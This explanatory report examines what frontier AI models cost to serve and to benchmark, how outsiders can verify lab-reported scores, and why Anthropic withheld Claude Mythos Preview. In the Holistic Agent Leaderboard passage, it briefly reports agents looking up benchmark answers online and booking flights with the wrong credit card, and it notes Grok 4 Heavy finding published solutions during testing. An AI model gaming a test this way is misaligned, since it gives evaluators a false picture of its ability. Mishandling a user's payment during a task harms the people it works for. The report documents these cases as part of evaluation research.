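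On April 14, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and said it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on July 14. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives the reason that the new model had similar or better performance on many key capabilities "at much lower cost and latency". (Latency is the delay before a user gets an answer.) OpenAI's own results mostly support this:

| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
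| Price per million tokens, input / output | $75 / $150 | $2 / $8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 38.0% | 54.6% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.7% | 48.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 69.5% | 66.3% |
| MultiChallenge (instructions over a long conversation) | 43.8% | 38.3% |
| OpenAI's internal test of hard instructions | 54.0% | 49.1% |

GPT-4.5 was still a few points ahead on science questions and on following instructions, but at 19 to 38 times the price. Some developers wanted to keep it, and VentureBeat quotes one who considered it OpenAI's best model without reasoning. The Decoder reported that the hosts of the GPT-4.1 livestream joked, "We need those GPUs back." TechCrunch's *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5, its largest-ever AI model* quotes a spokesperson who said the company was dropping it "to prioritize building future models".

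OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size or what it cost to run. Erdil's cost model gives an estimate of about $4.53 per million tokens for serving the original GPT-4, based on an unofficial description of it. If GPT-4.5's price of $150 per million output tokens only covered the cost of serving it, that cost would have been 33 times as high. The price more likely included a large margin, perhaps to limit demand while chips were short.

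A high price per token does not by itself keep a model off the market. According to Kan and colleagues, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 at $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens, and that output price was higher than GPT-4.5's had been. GPT-4.5's problem was that much cheaper models did most of the same work as well or better. Kan and colleagues argue that buyers should look at the cost of a finished task, since a model with expensive tokens may need fewer of them. This also matters in the argument over whether Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its cost.

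*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) studied prices on three benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18. A lab with a very large model may therefore have only months to sell it before a smaller model matches it.

While GPT-4.5 was in the API, anyone willing to pay could check its scores. This was useful because OpenAI's own figures changed. In February it reported that o3-mini at high effort scored 61.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 23 points above GPT-4.5. In April it gave o3-mini 49.3%, a lead of 11 points. OpenAI described the February figures as "best internal performance", so a different harness may explain the change. After July 14 only paying ChatGPT users could use the model. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it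 would end that access on June 27, as it retired little-used models to "better serve our newer, most capable models".

### Llama 4 Behemoth: scores for an unfinished model

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd*, published on April 5, 2025, introduced two models that anyone could download, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth. Maverick had 400 billion weights, with 17 billion active for each token, and fit on one eight-chip server. Behemoth had nearly two trillion, with 288 billion active. Even at one byte per weight, it would need about 25 H100s to hold its weights. Meta said it was "not yet" releasing Behemoth because training was still under way.

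Meta described Behemoth as a teacher model. It trained Maverick by "codistillation", in which Maverick learned from predictions that Behemoth made during pre-training, so the same large computation was used for both models. Meta ran Behemoth separately only for text it had added to Maverick's training data. Behemoth needs about 17 times as much computation per token as Maverick, which was an obvious reason to offer the public Maverick instead. Meta reported that distillation had brought "substantial quality improvements" but did not say how large they were.

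Meta also said that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Its chart gave Behemoth 95.0% on MATH-500 and 73.7% on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4.5 had 71.4%. That 2.3-point lead is about five questions, a gap chance could easily produce. OpenAI's two published GPQA scores for GPT-4.5, from February and April, differ by nearly as much. Meta compared Behemoth only with models answering without extended reasoning, which left out reasoning models such as o3-mini, for which OpenAI had already reported 79.7% on GPQA.

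Outsiders could not check even these modest claims, because Meta had run the tests itself on a checkpoint that nobody else had. Behemoth was also still in training, which could make it better or worse. The scores were reasonable evidence that it was roughly as good as its rivals at answering exam questions, but weak evidence of how it would do as a product. Someone choosing between Scout and Maverick could learn more by testing those two directly. The student models' results could not confirm the teacher's either, since a good student's quality may come from its other training data.

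The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had moved Behemoth's release from April to June and then to the autumn or later. Its unnamed sources said that engineers were struggling to improve the model and that some staff doubted it was enough of an advance to release. In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor results in internal tests, and stopped work on it after setting up a new "superintelligence" lab. Lockwood likewise writes in *Llama 4* that Meta abandoned the model before release because of poor performance.

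None of these accounts gives serving cost as the reason, but it probably mattered. A model that is expensive to run has to be clearly better than smaller ones to be worth releasing, and a lead of five exam questions would not be enough. But the reports of disappointing results are better evidence about Meta's decision than the model's size.

### The Maverick that topped the leaderboard

The same announcement led to a dispute over a score that outsiders could check. Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess, where a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. At launch Maverick ranked second, or fifth after the site adjusted for the style of the answers, according to the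 forum post *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*.

The Maverick that people could download was a different version from the one on LMArena, which users soon noticed gave much longer answers, full of emoji. LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's contests and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. It then changed its rules and added the downloadable version, which came in around 32nd place. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but a reader who took 1417 as the downloadable model's rating would have been badly misled.

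At the same time, Meta faced a more serious accusation, that it had trained the Llama 4 models on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said this was "simply not true" and blamed the uneven quality users saw on early problems with the software running the models. The LMArena episode does not contradict his denial, since a lab can tune a model to please voters without training it on test questions.

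Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. His account supports the complaint about mixed versions and extends it beyond the one leaderboard, though he had not run the team that built Llama 4. It does not support the accusation about training on test questions. Outsiders who doubted Maverick's scores could download the model and rerun the benchmarks, but they could not check whether Behemoth's scores had the same problem because Meta had not released it.

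## What an outside test of an expensive model costs, and what a smaller test can show

Anyone who doubted Maverick's scores could download the model and rerun the tests. When a lab offers a model only through its own service, outside testers have to pay the lab for every token they use. For the most capable models of 2026, one programming benchmark costs several hundred dollars to run, and a broad set costs several thousand. Testers who can't afford a full run can try a few tasks instead, but a small sample can resolve only some kinds of doubt.

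### The bill for one model

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines each new model's results on a set of benchmarks into a single score, the Intelligence Index. In June 2026 the index had ten benchmarks. A full run cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new flagship, and $4,970 for the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. More than a fifth of the Fable 5 bill came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions from many disciplines. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported paying about $2,200 for that benchmark, more than it had paid to run it on any other model.

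The $9,940 figure is probably too high because labs charge less for repeated text. An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so most of the input is text the lab's servers have already processed and stored. Anthropic charged $1 per million tokens for stored text and $10 for new text. A week after the launch, Artificial Analysis changed its benchmarks and began reporting how stored text affected its costs. It also began publishing an average cost per task, which was $3.25 for Fable 5, $1.78 for Opus 4.8, $0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights.

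A later test gives a rough lower limit for the cost of testing Fable 5. In September, Artificial Analysis tested the next version, Fable 5.1, which generated 143.7 million tokens at its highest effort setting, about 1.7 times as many as Fable 5. That implies about 85 million tokens for Fable 5, which would cost about $4,200 at $50 per million output tokens, before any charge for input. A full run on Fable 5 probably cost between $4,200 and $9,940, depending on the version of the index and how stored text was treated.

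The effort setting affects the cost of a test more than the accounting method does. At low effort, Fable 5.1 wrote 13.1 million tokens, which cost $655, and scored 58 on the index. At maximum effort, the output alone cost about $7,200 and the score was 66. A tester with little money can use the low setting, but the result is weak evidence for or against a score the lab announced at the high one.

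Artificial Analysis has since replaced most of the benchmarks with harder ones. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* page now lists a cost of $10.85 per task at the model's second-highest effort setting, which scored 50. The highest setting scored 49, so the extra computing produced no measurable gain. Multiplying $10.85 by the number of tasks would overstate the total, because the figure is a weighted average. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 3,000 of the roughly 5,200 tasks in the index are short factual questions, which cost little. The expensive tasks are long projects. In one benchmark, an agent receives thousands of files and must produce finished business documents. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) puts the cost of this benchmark at $22.30 per task for Fable 5, so its 91 tasks cost about $2,000.

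Testing a model has become more expensive. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, written when o3-mini was one of the newest reasoning models, puts the cost of testing GPT-4o at $109. By then Artificial Analysis had spent about $5,200 on 12 reasoning models, an average of about $430 each, and about $2,400 on more than 80 other models, an average of at most $30 each. Testing Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 cost $1,498, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. Costs rose partly because the index now contains longer tasks.

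Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in benchmarks that stayed the same. Any given score became cheaper to reach, but the cost of running a benchmark on new models stayed flat or rose, because the models were larger and wrote more before answering. When they held the cost of a run fixed, scores on the science questions of GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast.

Falling prices help customers much more than they help people who check claims. In July 2026, five weeks after Fable 5 launched, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one point of it and cost $1.04 a task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. Customers could switch to the cheaper model, but anyone who wanted to check Anthropic's scores for Fable 5 still had to pay to run Fable 5.

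The cost of running an agent benchmark is hard to predict from a price list. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects the costs, as of June 2026, of running three frontier models in one harness, OpenHands, on four programming benchmarks and on GAIA, a set of questions that combine web search with reasoning.

| Benchmark (number of tasks) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
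| Commit0 (54) | $64 | $300 | $674 |
| GAIA (165) | $297 | $122 | $1,305 |
| SWT-bench (500) | $810 | $460 | $735 |
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | $935 | $760 | $715 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (517) | $641 | $1,453 | $2,270 |
| All five (1,736) | $2,747 | $3,095 | $5,699 |

Claude 5 was the cheapest of the three on SWE-bench Verified but cost more than ten times as much as GPT-5.5 on GAIA. Token use depends on the kind of task and on how soon the model stops an unsuccessful attempt, so a tester may not know what a test will cost until it is under way.

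For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the largest academic effort of this kind, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. That sum leaves out a good deal of labour. Before the team built a common harness, preparing a single benchmark could take one person a week. Running one could take weeks until the team spread the work over hundreds of rented machines.

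The money also paid for complete records of what the agents did. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on HuggingFace, a website that hosts AI datasets, and looked up the answers. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. The team discovered only after paying for the runs that one harness for a customer-service test had leaked data to the agents, and they had to discard the results. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some companies change the weights behind a model's name without notice, so two testers who pay for the same model a month apart may be testing different weights. Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons, so a lab's most expensive setting is not always its best.

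### ARC Prize's $10,000 limit

The ARC Prize Foundation is a small nonprofit that had to check an expensive model when it tested o3. Its *Official Testing Policy* now limits each run on its semi-private tasks to $10,000, which is an average of $100 a task for a set of 100. An invented case can help explain the other rules.

Suppose a lab wants a verified score for an unreleased model that costs $60 a task at medium effort and $300 at high effort. The foundation first decides whether to test it. It normally accepts commercial models only from companies with more than $10 million a month in revenue, because it believes a company with many customers has less reason to tune a model to one benchmark. The lab must also agree not to retain any data, so that the tasks stay secret. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because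 Anthropic required data retention.

The medium-effort run on 100 tasks would cost $6,000 and could go ahead. The foundation does not average several runs, so it would run the test once. It leaves tools such as code execution switched off unless it declares otherwise. It would calculate the cost from the retail price per token, not the lab's own costs. An unreleased model has no retail price, so the foundation has to use another model's. In a note on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, ARC Prize describes provisional costs based on the price of Gemini 3 Pro and promises to test the unreleased model again after release.

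The foundation would then publish the result no later than 30 days after the model's public release. The written rules deny sponsors any embargo, so under them the lab could not delay publication by threatening to withdraw a donation. This matters because ARC Prize takes money from the companies it tests. Five frontier labs helped pay for its third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about that lab, and a panel of outside academics reviews the method but not each result.

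The leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The high-effort run would cost $30,000, so a reader would see the medium-effort score but no verified high-effort score. The foundation promises to explain when it omits an effort level. If a model starts a run but fails to return every answer, the foundation counts the missing tasks as wrong, as it did with o3 at medium effort.

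The lab could still announce its own high-effort score or submit it to the foundation's Community Leaderboard, which lists results after a light review but does not verify them. The foundation sometimes promotes an exceptional entry to the verified list, but only if the entry is open source, costs at most $10,000 to run and uses services that anyone can buy. A withheld model fails the last condition. A lab with a very expensive model therefore cannot get a verified score at its best setting, even if it is willing to pay for the whole test.

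Under the current rules, the foundation would list o3-preview's 75.7% score from the cheaper run, but the widely reported 87.5% would remain unverified because the run that produced it cost about 46 times the limit. A fixed dollar limit will also exclude more settings over time if the cost of running the most advanced models keeps rising as fast as Gundlach and colleagues measured.

### Testing by hand

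Some models take more work to test because the lab offers no API. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) each sold an especially compute-intensive model through a chat website: GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy. Epoch AI tested all three on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems can take an expert weeks to solve. Its staff gave each model the 48 private problems through the website with a simple prompt, then graded the answers by hand. The models could search the web and run code.

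GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, a record at the time. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved five, and Grok 4 Heavy solved fewer still. OpenAI then released an API for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch ran the same problems again in its usual harness. The model again solved six, though not all the same ones. Across both runs it solved eight different problems, so it solved four twice and four only once.

A website gives a tester much less control than an API. The tester can't set the reasoning effort or switch off a tool, and usually can't see how many tokens the model used. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a separate review that xAI paid for, found that Grok 4 Heavy kept searching the web and finding published solutions to the problems it was supposed to solve. This is less of a risk with FrontierMath, because its problems are private.

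Testers sometimes replace a model they can't access with an imitation. Grok 4 Heavy runs several copies of Grok 4 in parallel and compares their answers, so xAI suggested sampling the ordinary Grok 4 several times and taking the best result. MathArena, which tests models on recent mathematics competitions, had Grok 4 generate 32 answers to each problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and choose between them in a knockout tournament. The model scored 12% with MathArena's standard prompt and 21% with a prompt that xAI recommended. Neither score could confirm or refute a claim about Grok 4 Heavy, because nobody outside xAI knew how closely the imitation matched it.

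### Why a one-problem lead means little

A benchmark is a sample of all the problems that its authors could have written. A model that solves 13% of this sample might have solved more or less of another. The standard error measures the usual size of that difference. For a score p on n independent problems it is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 6 out of 48, p is 0.125 and the standard error is √(0.125 × 0.875 / 48), or about 4.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 25%, extending further above the score than below it because a score can't fall below zero. GPT-5 Pro led Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem, or 2.1 percentage points, which Epoch said was not statistically significant.

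The two models faced the same problems, which removes some of the luck, since neither had an easier set. But the two GPT-5 Pro runs show that plenty remained. Each run included two solutions that the other missed. The model thus disagreed with itself on four problems while leading its rival by one. From those four disagreements, one can estimate that a single run's total varies by about 1.4 problems even when the problems stay the same. The difference between two such models would vary by about two. (The harness changed between the runs, and this may account for some of the disagreement.)

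Running a model again on the same problems reduces this second kind of error but not the first. If Epoch had run GPT-5 Pro a hundred times, it would have known precisely how well the model did on those 48 problems, but would still have been unsure how it would do on others of the same kind. Adding problems reduces both errors, but slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two models with true scores of 66% and 63% needs about 4,000 tasks for each model if the tests are independent, and SWE-bench Verified has 500.

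Sampling error also affects ARC Prize's check for overfitting. Before it verifies a community entry on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation wants the entry's public and semi-private scores to be within 3 points of each other. If each set has 120 tasks, as the foundation's competition set does, a system that can solve half the tasks in both would miss that target by chance about two times in three. A gap of more than 3 points is therefore weak evidence of cheating, unless the foundation has matched the two sets closely enough to remove much of this chance variation.

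### Auditing a large claim with a few tasks

A small sample is more useful for checking a large discrepancy than a small one. Suppose an auditor in early 2025 could have run o3-preview at its most expensive setting and wanted to know whether it solved about 88% of the semi-private ARC puzzles or only 53%, the rate of the released o3 at medium effort. Each task costs $4,560 at the price ARC Prize now uses.

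With $10,000, the auditor can afford two tasks. A model with a true success rate of 53% would solve both 28% of the time (0.53 × 0.53). One with a true rate of 88% would fail at least one 23% of the time. Two correct answers should therefore raise the odds that the true rate is 88% rather than 53% by a factor of less than three, and one wrong answer should not be enough to reject the claim of 88%.

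The table shows how the test improves with more tasks. In each row the auditor picks the tasks at random and rejects the claim if the number of correct answers is at or below the cutoff.

| Tasks | Cost | Reject the 88% claim at | Chance of rejecting it if it is true | Chance of rejecting it if the true rate is 53% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9,120 | 1 or fewer correct | 23% | 72% |
| 6 | $27,360 | 3 or fewer correct | 2.6% | 60% |
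| 12 | $54,720 | 8 or fewer correct | 4.6% | 89% |
| 24 | $109,440 | 17 or fewer correct | 1.9% | 98% |

Twelve tasks give a reasonable test for about $55,000, an eighth of the cost of the full set. The auditor can save more by running them one at a time and stopping once the result is certain. The claim passes when the model has nine correct answers and fails when it has four wrong ones, because it can then no longer reach nine. Stopping early reduces the average number of tasks to about ten (roughly $46,000) if the claim is true and about eight (roughly $37,000) if the true rate is 53%.

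This works only because 88% and 53% are far apart. If the true rate were 75.7%, the score from the cheaper run, the auditor would need about 78 tasks for similar confidence, which would cost about $355,000. Choosing the tasks at random is just as important. If the lab picks the twelve tasks, or the auditor starts with those that finish fastest, the probabilities in the table no longer apply.

An auditor with only $10,000 would do better to check the cheaper claim. Running all 100 puzzles with 6 samples each costs $2,680, or about $27 a puzzle. The result would have a standard error of about 4 points, small enough to distinguish 76% from 53%. This test would not verify the 88% claim, but if the cheaper score is confirmed, the lab deserves somewhat more trust on the expensive one.

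Ordinary models are cheaper to test. GPT-5.5 cost $1.52 a task on SWE-bench Verified, so a twelve-task audit would cost about $18. For a similar amount, an outsider can expose a greatly exaggerated score for most models on sale, but checking a small lead at the top of a leaderboard is expensive.

### Regrading published answers

Re-marking a lab's published answers costs almost nothing by comparison, since the tester buys no tokens. Epoch's review of Grok 4 includes an example. xAI had announced that Grok 4 Heavy scored 62% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, in which contestants write full proofs and graders give each up to seven points. xAI's own staff had marked the proofs. The company told Epoch that the model reliably solved three of the six problems and sometimes came close on the two hardest. It gave Epoch the top-rated solutions to those two and to one of the three the model had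 solved.

Epoch's reviewer found errors in the proofs for both of the hardest problems. One proof relied on a step that holds only for a finite number of points, while the problem allowed infinitely many. The other showed how to divide cupcakes fairly if people could take fractions of them, but the problem required whole ones. The reviewer would have given the second proof a lower mark than xAI did.

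The model reportedly came close "some of the time", but Epoch could not check how often because it had only the solutions that xAI rated highest. An auditor can learn more about the success rate by buying even twelve new attempts than by examining a thousand published successes.

Epoch recommends that outsiders grade proofs against a common rubric without knowing which model wrote them. Failing that, it suggests that a lab commit to a grading guide before the test, then publish the solutions and marks. Committing to the guide would prevent the lab from loosening its standards after seeing the answers. It would not limit the number of attempts, so the lab would also have to publish every attempt. Epoch knew of no company that met its standard at the time.

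### Cheaper ways to run a benchmark

Researchers have tried to reduce the cost of a full run in several ways, the oldest of which is to choose a small set of informative tasks. A task that every model solves, or that none solves, does not help rank them. Researchers can use past models' results to pick tasks that tend to separate strong models from weak ones, or to find groups of tasks that the same models pass and keep one from each group. Shi and colleagues describe earlier methods that select a handful of such "anchor" tasks or build a compact set whose scores follow those of the whole benchmark. Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for CritPt, a physics benchmark of 70 problems. It counts only a hard subset of 40 towards its index and reports results on the full set separately.

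A selected set works as long as new models resemble the old ones. If a new model is unusually good at one kind of task, its score on anchors chosen from its predecessors' results may hide or exaggerate that strength. A lab that knows which 30 tasks stand for 500 can also concentrate on those 30. A random sample is safer for auditing a disputed claim, though it needs more tasks.

Choosing fewer tasks leaves the cost of each task unchanged. *EarlyEval* aims to reduce that cost by stopping an agent once its success or failure looks predictable. In one example from Shi and colleagues, an agent had to fix a program that returned file paths with the wrong kind of slash. It made the correct one-line change at step 23, then spent another 22 steps testing it. An observer who knew the right answer could have stopped the run at about half the cost.

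Two classifiers make this decision, one trained to predict success and the other failure. After each step, they make predictions based on how often the agent has edited or tested the code, whether it is repeating itself, what error messages it has received and, where a reference solution exists, whether it has touched the right files. If either classifier's confidence passes a set threshold, the harness stops the agent and records the predicted result. Shi and colleagues trained the classifiers on more than 21,000 finished runs and tested them each time on an agent whose runs they had left out of the training.

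On SWE-bench Verified, the method stopped about 35% of runs, and 95% of its predictions were right. It saved 26% of the steps, 33% of the input tokens and 29% of the output tokens. An agent's score changed by 1.1 points on average, and the ranking of 16 agents hardly changed. On the other two benchmarks, which cover command-line work and tool use, it saved 13% to 25% of the steps, and 89% to 97% of its predictions were right. Scores on those benchmarks changed by up to about two points on average. The method would save somewhat over $200 on a $760 run.

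That trade-off works well for a team that tests its own agent every week, as Shi and colleagues intend, but less well for a dispute over a frontier score. The classifiers learn from the successes and failures of earlier agents, so they might misjudge a much stronger model that can recover from a position in which all of those agents failed. An average error of one or two points is also as large as many of the leads that labs advertise. Finally, the method needs a run with visible intermediate steps, so it could not have helped with o3-preview, whose $4,560 went to reasoning before it gave an answer, with no actions in between.

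Another approach is to run part of a benchmark and stop when the result is clear. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, tested this on public records of completed benchmarks. The records show which tasks each agent passed, so Huang could reveal the results in random order and check when a partial run would have supported the same verdict on two agents as the full run. At each point, the verdict could be that agent A was better than agent B, that it was not, or that the comparison was still undecided.

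Huang counted a partial run as sufficient if it met four targets. It could wrongly favor agent A in at most 5% of the cases where A was not better, and wrongly reject A in at most 5% of the cases where A was better. It could leave at most 25% of comparisons undecided. At most 5% of cases could end in a verdict without a fair share of tasks from each group, such as the bugs from each software project, because an agent that leads on one project may lose on the rest.

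The share of tasks needed just to tell which agent scored higher varied widely between benchmarks. It was 15% for AppWorld, which tests agents that operate everyday apps, 25% for tau-bench, which tests customer service, and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. For the related SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough, because partial runs seldom gave a wrong result but left too many comparisons undecided.

Requiring a strict ranking adds to the difficulty, because a single task can decide which of two close agents is ahead. Huang needed fewer SWE-bench Lite tasks to test whether one agent led by more than 5 or 10 points. Relaxing the coverage rule by one task per group also reduced the share of tasks needed for a strict ranking to 75%. These figures come from finished records of particular agents, so the same share may not be enough for a new model. Huang also warns against running the cheapest tasks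 first, because they may provide little information about the agents being compared. The missing answers in ARC Prize's first test of o3 had a similar effect, because the hard puzzles were the ones that timed out.

For the closest contests, stopping early saves very little. Running 90% of SWE-bench Verified on GPT-5.5 would cost about $684 instead of $760.

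## Claude Mythos Preview: withheld for danger, for cost, or for both

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, called it its most capable model, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Meta had published scores for Behemoth while still training it, but Mythos Preview was finished, and dozens of organisations had access to it. Anthropic said it kept everyone else out because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics suspected that the company lacked the chips to serve it. There is evidence for both explanations, including some for each in an early draft of Anthropic's announcement.

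### The leaked draft

The public learned about the model by accident, after Anthropic misconfigured its blog software and left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone, as Nolan (2026) reported on March 26 in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. One file was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model in a new tier above Opus, until then the company's largest and most expensive line. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing such a model with a few customers.

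In the draft, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It proposed giving defenders access first so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic also wrote that the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and that the company was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). It planned to start with a small group and gradually widen access through the API.

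By April 7 the plan had changed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic hoped to release later models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It no longer mentioned the cost of serving the model as an obstacle.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, which had eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

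Anthropic explained its decision in a technical report, the *System Card* (2026). In the company's tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability could help defenders fix flaws or help criminals break in. Anthropic said it was withholding the model "largely" for this reason, and its terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity.

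According to a footnote in the card, the decision did not come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Under that policy, Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. Anthropic therefore withheld Mythos Preview by choice, and outsiders had no published threshold for judging that choice.

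Three days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called finance leaders together to discuss the model's threat to banks, according to GZERO Media. GZERO also noted reports that some unauthorised users had gained access to the model.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more partners, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

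### Signs of a chip shortage

The suspicion about capacity was reasonable, because Anthropic was growing faster than it had planned. The Information reported that the company's annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, and that its services had become less reliable because server capacity had not kept up.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, quantified the shortfall in an interview with the journalist Emily Chang, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). The company had planned for its computing to grow tenfold in a year, but its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter. Four such quarters would multiply revenue by about 80, eight times the growth Anthropic had prepared for. Amodei denied that the company had bought too little computing. He said a company with enough demand could always get more, but that "It might just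 take a month or two."

Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI told its investors the Mythos delay was due to a lack of computing power. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and has an obvious interest in that explanation, and it could not directly observe Anthropic's operations.

Around the end of April, Coinlive reported that the White House had a similar worry that the government would run short of computing for its own use if Anthropic gave the model to more companies. Anthropic had signed contracts for new capacity with Amazon, Google and Broadcom but was not yet using it. The government was not competing with Anthropic for customers, so its concern is somewhat better evidence of a shortage, although relations between the two were poor.

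Anthropic maintained that it withheld the model purely for safety. In early May, Lee (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that the accusation was nevertheless growing louder as the company's reliability problems became widely known.

The partner programme probably needed little of Anthropic's capacity. At a revenue rate of $19 billion a year, the company would have taken in about $3.3 billion in the nine weeks between the announcement and the public release. Even if the partners had used all $100 million of their credits in that time, that would have equalled only about 3% of those sales. This is only a rough guide to computing use, since Anthropic may have priced Mythos Preview with a different margin from its other models. But a small share is consistent with either explanation, because a lab that restricts a model to about 50 organisations will use little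 computing power on it whether it is worried about hackers or short of chips.

High running costs alone are a poor explanation for why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. In April, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 Pro to anyone at higher prices than Anthropic charged its partners for Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have sold its model to the public at $25 and $125 and let the price limit demand, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-4.5, or capped each customer's use. A chip shortage would explain high prices and strict limits better than a complete refusal to sell to the public.

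### What happened when the model class went on sale

The two explanations imply different next steps for Anthropic. If the problem was cost or capacity, Anthropic should have opened the model to everyone once it was cheaper to run or new chips had arrived, and would then have had no reason to keep a restricted version. If the problem was danger, the public release should have come with new barriers against hacking, and a version without them should have stayed restricted even after the price fell.

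On June 9, Anthropic launched Fable 5, which anyone could buy, and Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) confirms that the two had the same underlying model. Fable 5 passed flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8, which is called a fallback. *Anthropic Prices Claude Mythos 5 At $10 Per Million Tokens* reports that Mythos 5 remained available only to Glasswing partners and the US government's cyber defenders, and gives the same input price for both models.

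The best evidence for the danger explanation is that Anthropic sold one version of the model to the public and restricted the other. The two versions should cost about the same to run, so cost cannot explain the difference. Anthropic did the same with the next versions in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 was generally available while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. In October, Anthropic let more security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer of the usual blocks. Being willing to pay was not enough to qualify.

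The prices, however, fit what Anthropic wrote about cost in the leaked draft. The table combines the figures already given with Anthropic's price list for Mythos 5.1 and the price Willison recorded for Fable 5.2.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Who could use it | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Security partners | $25 / $125 |
| Fable 5 | June | Anyone | $10 / $50 |
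| Mythos 5.1 | September | Vetted partners | $10 / $50 |
| Fable 5.1 | September | Anyone | $10 / $50 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | Anyone | $8 / $40 |

The price of this class of model fell by 60% in the nine weeks before Anthropic offered it to the public. At the rate that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the whole market, the price of a given level of performance would fall by only a quarter to a third in that time. Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8, which was a fifth of the price of Mythos Preview and half the price of Fable 5.

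Anthropic may have cut the price because it had made the model more efficient, as it had said it would need to do. It may have trained a smaller model, since Mythos 5 was an upgrade and not the same model as Mythos Preview. Or it may have accepted a lower margin to win customers. The price cut alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The April price is also a weak guide to cost because it applied to a small group whose first $100 million of use was free.

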